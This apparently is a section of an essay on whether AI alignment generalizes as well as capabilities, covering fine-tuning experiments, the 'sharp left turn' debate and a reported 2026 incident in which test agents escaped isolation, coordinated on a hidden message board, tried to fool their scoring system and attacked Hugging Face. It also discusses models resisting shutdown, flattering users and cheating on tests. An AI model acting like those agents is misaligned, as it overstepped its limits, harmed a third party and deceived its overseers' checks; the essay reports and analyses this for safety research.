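The result seems solid for these models. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) independently tested the released versions and measured misconduct rates of 3% and 11% for the models trained on documents and examples, against 48% and 14% for the comparison method. But the advantage on Qwen3-32B depends on how many examples the comparison method gets. As Li and colleagues increased the number towards 80,000, the comparison method caught up, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero. This fits the underspecification account, since enough examples can settle what the documents would otherwise settle. The test may also have become too easy to show a difference between the methods.

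The documents helped more when they explained the reasons for the rules. Qwen2.5 models trained on a bare list of rules reinterpreted their safety policies to justify doing harm in 20% of cases. The rate fell to 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules, and to 2% when they added explanations instead.

### How easily conflicting examples change a value

The cheese result held up less well than the agent tests. When Baines and colleagues repeated it on six models, they pointed out that documents praising affordability may make a model favour cheap things whether or not it ever sees the cheese examples. To show that the documents change what a model learns from the examples, the two together must do more than the sum of their separate effects. If T is the strength of a preference, this interaction is

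T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

Suppose a model favours the cheaper option 40% of the time with neither the documents nor the examples, 50% with only the documents, 45% with only the examples and 70% with both. The separate effects are 10 and 5 points, but the combined effect is 30. The interaction is the 15 points beyond their sum. Baines and colleagues calculated it for two values in each of the six models. It was clearly positive in six of the 12 cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Because they lacked some of the original materials and trained each model only once, their results are reason to doubt the effect's size and reliability, but not its existence.

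Baines and colleagues ran their main experiment in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model could follow a charter designed to share work fairly, or maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about one of these motives, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice of crew. When the motives later conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit-trained model maximised profit 92% of the time.

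They then repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit-trained model maximised profit only 46% of the time. Yet the charter-trained model still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

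Underspecification helps explain this large reversal. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, so only the 164 new ones distinguished between them, and all of those supported the same motive. The CoinRun agents changed their goal for much the same reason when 2% of their levels had a randomly placed coin. It is more surprising that so many documents had so little effect against so few examples.

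The value was less fragile in the agent tests. Qwen2.5's misconduct rate rose from 6% to 31% when 2% of the examples contradicted the spec. When 20% did, it rose to 67%, about where the model started. Without the documents, contradictions in 2% of the examples raised the rate to 65%. Qwen3 got worse more gradually and returned to its starting rate only when 80% of its examples contradicted the spec. The documents gave both models some protection, but the amount varied greatly between them.

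The charter experiments also tested whether a model would apply rules it had read about but never seen demonstrated in fine-tuning. Five of the seven clauses appeared in the examples, and models learned those almost perfectly. On the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53%, but Gemma-3-27B's only from 26% to 37%. The same problem arose when Baines and colleagues taught models a skill. They invented a dialect of Python and demonstrated only four of its eight unusual rules. Further training on those four made the models less likely to follow the other four. Incomplete examples can therefore weaken either a skill or a value without any single step becoming too hard.

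In a version with reinforcement learning, some models wrote out their reasoning before choosing. A charter-trained model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. It may have forgotten some of the rules or ignored them. The latter would be another case of a model that can state a value but does not act on it.

### How unfamiliar the tests were

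All these tests differ from the training, but mostly only modestly. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that a test for cheating at code and a test for truthfulness about medicine may both depend on a general tendency towards honesty. They see this as part of their hypothesis, which is reasonable because a value that carries to new settings presumably does so through something the settings share. But the tests don't show what would happen in a situation with less in common. Li and colleagues' email agents faced a larger shift, from short chats to a long task with tools and a reason to misbehave, but they still worked in an ordinary office and dealt with familiar kinds of wrongdoing.

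It is also hard to tell how much the scores depend on the graders, which are often language models. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which the measured rate of emergent misalignment changed substantially when a different judge scored the same answers, so they used two judges from different model families. A model trained to satisfy one automated grader may also learn a style that appeals to others. The physician-written criteria in some of the health evaluations partly protect against this. CoinRun doesn't have this problem, because the game itself records whether the agent reached the coin.

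Few of the experiments change the test situation in steps, so they rarely show whether a value fails gradually or suddenly. Baines and colleagues came close by varying the extra cost of the charter's choice of crew over the cheapest one. When its fine-tuning included only ambiguous examples, the charter-trained model followed the charter at about the same rate however high the extra cost was. When the fine-tuning included the 2% of conflicting examples, its compliance fell sharply as the extra cost rose. This isn't quite comparable to a failure in arithmetic, because a higher price makes the temptation stronger without making the situation less familiar. But it does show that a small part of the training data can determine whether a model keeps to a value under pressure.

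## What cliffs imply for the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment

Baines and colleagues' charter-trained models could still pick out the cheapest crew after they had largely stopped following the charter. Some researchers expect this to become the usual pattern in very capable AI systems. In their words, capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning that a system remains skilled in situations where it no longer pursues what its developers intended.

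### Soares's claim

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicts that an AI system will eventually become competent in fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment will fail at the same time. He calls this the "sharp left turn". The system wouldn't have to redesign itself for this to happen. Humans reached the Moon with brains that natural selection had never tested on rocket engineering, and Soares expects AI to become similarly broad in its skills.

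His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes. This worked through hunger and sexual desire, since those ancestors couldn't reason about genes. Modern people can reason about them, but still don't eat or have sex in order to spread them, and they invented condoms. Their abilities grew enormously, but their motives no longer reliably lead them to pass on more genes.

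The general argument is that systems learn the same ways of thinking from many different tasks, because an accurate picture of the world helps with almost anything. Soares compares good thinking to a well that systems slide into once they get close enough. But good thinking is equally useful for very different goals, and nothing comparable pulls a system towards the goal its developers want. Greater competence may even undo earlier training, because a system trained not to resist being switched off has a reason to resist once it understands that being switched off would frustrate its goal.

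Soares imagines a company that concludes alignment is easy after successfully training a system to follow instructions in games, accept shutdown and answer moral questions. Those results wouldn't reassure him, because a system can learn the right answers to moral questions without making them its aims. He says a better scientific understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify the levels in advance. He admits that sceptics are therefore likely to remain sceptical until it is too late. He may still be right, but his claim deserves less confidence than one that has survived serious tests, because so few early observations could count against it.

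### The case that alignment generalizes further

Steven Byrnes (2025) reviews the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and names Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope as defenders of the opposite view, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. As Byrnes summarizes their argument, people can usually say what they want long before anyone knows how to bring it about. For instance, Byrnes is against making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one. An AI system that learned such preferences could apply them to actions that nobody can yet perform.

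Millidge takes the fact that reward models are often very simple as evidence that judging outcomes is easier than achieving them. Developers can build a useful reward model by adding a small network, or even a single layer, to an existing language model. But the added part relies on the large model's ability to process the text, so its small size doesn't show that the whole judgment is simple. Larger reward models also held up better under optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

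Millidge also compares values to proofs, which are usually easier to check than to find. That comparison seems too favourable, because a good society has no exact standard of correctness like the one for proofs. Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of slavery shows that whole populations can misjudge a practice they can see. Still, most of us find it easier to recognise a good outcome than to produce one, so the general point has some force.

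Millidge also argues that uncertainty about values is easy to handle safely. If a system can't tell whether people would approve of a plan, it can assume that they wouldn't. An agent could still be useful if it avoided morally doubtful plans, though it would get very little done if it avoided every uncertain step in practical planning. But this only works if the system can detect when it is uncertain, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost.

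Millidge adds that young children know what they want well before they can get it. This is true, but a child can know what she wants without wanting what her parents want, and only the latter would be a good parallel for alignment. Millidge does accept that a capable system could find and exploit a reward model's errors, and that researchers don't fully understand how to instil values in an agent.

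These arguments make it likely that capable models will understand human values. Soares could accept that, since his claim is about what a system pursues.

Pope objects to the evolutionary analogy. A brain that updates itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates, but in most species nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Human culture began to pass knowledge between generations. Pope calculates that even if only a ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The leap in human capabilities therefore came from removing an unusual bottleneck. AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of discarding billions of steps of learning every generation, so they have no comparable bottleneck to remove.

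Pope also argues that ancient and modern people are more like separate training runs than like one trained system before and after a distribution shift, because each brain learns from its own surroundings. This seems right, and it makes evolution weak evidence about how a trained network will behave. It does not affect Soares's more general argument about goals, which does not depend on how human brains learn.

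Pope doesn't rule out sudden progress, which might come from AI systems speeding up AI research or collecting their own training data. He expects current alignment methods to mostly keep working in either case, though he considers the second riskier because training data shapes a model's values more than architecture does. He suggests testing this by combining existing alignment methods with recent capability advances and measuring how often the advances make the methods less effective.

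### Autonomy and supervision

Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor guide to the details of AI training, but he thinks Pope explains only part of human progress. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody had given them new data. They generate ideas, select the ones that make sense, and build on those. A system that can do this by itself keeps changing its own situation, because each discovery gives it options its designers never considered.

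To show what this could do to values, Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev, who created humans 100,000 years ago. She gave them a taste for sugar and a desire to explore, which both made sense in Africa at the time. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. The drives still work, but they now produce behaviour that Ev didn't foresee. Whether she should be disappointed depends on what she wanted, which Byrnes deliberately leaves open.

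Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. If people review each new discovery, they can tell the system what they think of the options the discovery creates, and Millidge's arguments look good. If the system works alone for a long time, its original motives have to survive repeated changes in what it knows and can do. Byrnes expects developers to build the second kind of system and is mostly pessimistic about it, although he considers it an open question whether good motives would persist.

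One reader replied that Ev gave humans only a few crude drives, whereas language models learn from court judgments, philosophy books and millions of stories about how people felt. The reader also expects models to improve gradually enough for developers to correct problems along the way. Byrnes answered that evidence from current models can't settle the matter, because they have not yet begun open-ended learning without human help. He wrote this in early 2025, and agents have since become considerably more independent.

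### What cliffs add to the dispute

Capability cliffs refute the simplest version of the claim, that capabilities always generalize further than values. Shintani's adder failed when given sums one digit longer. In Hadeliya and colleagues' tests, Grok abruptly lost its ability to do harmless tasks, while its refusals seem to have declined more gradually.

Soares's claim is about systems whose capabilities have already started to generalize very well, so he doesn't defend that version. A model that can't add longer numbers hasn't reached that point yet, at least in arithmetic. We therefore learn little from cliffs about whether he is right about more capable AI.

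Cliffs are more of a problem for his picture of a well. He uses the laws of arithmetic to illustrate the simple structure underlying good thinking. Few skills have a simpler structure than addition, yet Shintani's adder didn't learn the general rule from a complete set of two-digit sums. So a network doesn't learn a rule just because the rule is simple. It also needs examples where the wrong rule gives the wrong answer, or some way to detect its mistake later. The CoinRun agents needed such examples to learn the intended goal.

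It also matters whether values and competence fail in the same cases. Suppose an agent in an unfamiliar setting remains competent in 60% of its runs, and its values fail in 50%. The table shows how often it would competently do something its developers didn't want.

| When the agent's values fail | Competent runs with failed values |
|---|---|
| As often as possible when it is also incompetent | 10% |
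| Independently of its competence | 30% |
| Only when it is competent | 50% |

Separate tests of skill and values would give the same two scores in all three cases, although the last is five times as dangerous as the first by this measure. To tell them apart, researchers would have to record both skill and values in the same runs. An agent whose values and competence failed together could still do damage, for example by deleting the wrong files, but it would be much less able to carry out a harmful plan or hide it.

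However, a cliff in one skill can leave an agent's other skills intact. An agent that can't solve its assigned problem may still be very good at finding a way to cheat, and it has more reason to cheat than one that can succeed honestly. A capability cliff could therefore help cause a failure of values, and a benchmark full of impossible problems might bring out misconduct that an easier one would not.

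### Whether mistakes correct themselves

A wrong sum tends to cause trouble for whoever relies on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes, says that "reality hits back" at false beliefs. He sees no similar correction for a goal that matches the intended one in every case the developers test but differs elsewhere.

Defenders of Soares's claim have since illustrated this difference with two examples. In one, a model has learned to start the answer to every logarithm problem with a 2. Asked for the base-10 logarithm of 5,000, it might output 2.699 instead of 3.699. A quick check would expose the mistake, because 10 to the power of 2.699 is about 500. If the model skipped the check and used the number to design a bridge, the results would be absurd. The model's goal is a bridge that stands, so it has a reason to find the error, and it can do so without help from its trainers.

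In the other example, developers try to teach a model to be nice, but their raters also reward flattery. The model ends up wanting to seem nice and to make people dependent on it. It may later notice this about itself, but no outside failure, such as a bridge collapsing, shows it that these values are wrong. Whether it tries to change depends on what it already values, and it could just as easily decide to give up niceness as flattery.

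Training can produce the same asymmetry. A badly built training environment often still teaches a useful skill. A model accidentally trained on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records would still learn something useful, and a model that cheats on a hard test may become more resourceful. But if raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, training pushes the model towards the wrong value. Greater capability helps with almost any goal, whereas rewarding the right values requires developers to know what good behaviour looks like and reward it accurately.

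On this view, a model may have learned the wrong value from familiar cases, so confusion in unfamiliar situations is not the main obstacle to alignment. That would make a capability cliff a poor analogy. A model that has learned to flatter can act against its developers' wishes without meeting anything new or making a mistake by its own standards.

The logarithm example makes self-correction look easier than it often is. A model needs some sign that its answer is wrong, a reason to care, and enough skill to find the cause. Shintani's adder had no way to check its sums. In Sinha and colleagues' running totals, earlier mistakes often led to new ones rather than to corrections. KataGo kept its blind spot for years because few opponents exploited it. Feedback on many important skills is also slow or ambiguous. Byrnes gives military strategy and economics as examples of fields without a perfect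 outside judge, although he thinks people can still make progress in them by noticing which ideas fit together.

That kind of judgment could help with values too. A model that cares about honesty might notice that flattering people conflicts with it and decide to stop. This correction depends on the model caring more about honesty than about flattery. If it cared more about flattery, it could resolve the same conflict by becoming less honest.

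A better reply is that developers could make a model want to have the values they intended. What people want is a fact about the world, so a more capable model would get better at learning it, and its alignment could then improve along with its other skills. Proponents of the self-correction argument accept this possibility but point out that training must first produce that desire and make it strong enough to override the model's other desires. Models seem to learn a good deal about human values from ordinary text, so the hard part is probably getting them to act on that knowledge.

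Some evidence suggests that models already respond to what people want. *Alignment will happen by default* discusses an insider-trading test in which the rate of misconduct was close to 0% when instructions strongly discouraged it and close to 100% when they strongly encouraged it. The post concludes that the model had been unsure what the humans intended and behaved once they made their intentions clear. That is a reasonable interpretation, but near-perfect compliance when developers encourage misconduct also shows that following instructions is different from having good values.

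*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes a more modest case for optimism. Image classifiers can be reliable enough to use despite adversarial examples, so AI systems with strange motives might also behave well enough. This may be true in ordinary use, but it is less reassuring when people can't check the results, which is the situation *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* warns about. That essay argues that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly, so good behaviour so far doesn't show that models behave well for the right reasons.

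Researchers could test the self-correction argument by training a model to believe a false rule about logarithms and to flatter users, then giving it long projects in which either could cause problems. If the argument is right, the model should work around the false rule but keep flattering people. They could also give some copies a clear description of what the developers had intended. If those copies stopped flattering users even when nobody was monitoring them, that would count against the claim that values have no outside point of reference.

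### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. It ran them as agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. Many of the agents found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is one of the few well-documented cases of very capable agents ignoring clear limits outside a simulation.

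The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, helped with the review. The reviewers found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

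Many of the agents on the board had problems that were unintentionally impossible to solve as set. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the problems. But they believed the scoring system would also check their methods and disqualify them for cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to fool or tamper with it.

According to METR, the attack grew out of this effort. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring system worked, not to steal answers. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the reviewers, adds that some agents gave other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular problems. Many agents tried to disguise their cheating from the scoring system, but the reviewers rarely found any that seemed motivated to deceive people.

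Hugging Face's investigators read the motive somewhat differently. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that they believe the agents guessed the platform might hold reference solutions and went looking for them. The investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions, while METR had around 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The transcripts are better evidence of motive, because a search for benchmark files could serve either purpose. However, the written reasoning may be incomplete, and to analyse it METR's reviewers relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

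OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of METR's investigators, suggests that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete the task. These explanations largely agree. They require only that the agents cared much more about passing the test than about staying within its limits, not that they wanted to harm Hugging Face.

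The agents clearly remained competent, as they divided up the work, shared discoveries and coordinated projects over several days. They also seem to have understood the limits, since METR describes agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. It looks much more as if they judged the attack correctly but did not act on that judgment, or competently pursued another goal, than as if they misjudged it.

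*Brief independent investigation* describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, and ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that a few others also refused. These refusals suggest that the agents' values could still affect their behavior, though not reliably.

The agents were also badly wrong about how they were scored. ITWeb reports that OpenAI's scoring system never checked how they had obtained their answers, so hiding the cheating did nothing for their scores. They couldn't easily discover this because they couldn't see the scoring system, and the attack was partly an attempt to find out. Their drive to correct their own beliefs therefore led them further outside their limits, while nothing in their situation similarly corrected their disregard for those limits. The self-correction argument predicts this asymmetry, although one incident can't show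 how common it is.

The incident also shows how a capability limit can contribute to a failure of values. According to ITWeb, 198 of the 898 problems (22%) had never been solved by any model. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible problems. OpenAI could estimate how much this mattered by giving otherwise identical agents either solvable or impossible problems and comparing how often they broke the rules.

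California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK. No court has tested the allegations, and the figure does not mean that there were 80 successful attacks. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says that all major AI developers face such risks, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The number of incidents is relevant to how often agents escape control, but it doesn't explain why these agents attacked Hugging Face.

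The incident less clearly shows alignment failing to generalize. OpenAI says that it had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the internal research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release. We therefore don't know how firmly its training had instilled respect for such limits. The agents may also have behaved this way before. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If training rewarded some of the resulting cheating, the agents carried a learned habit into the evaluation, and the failure began in training.
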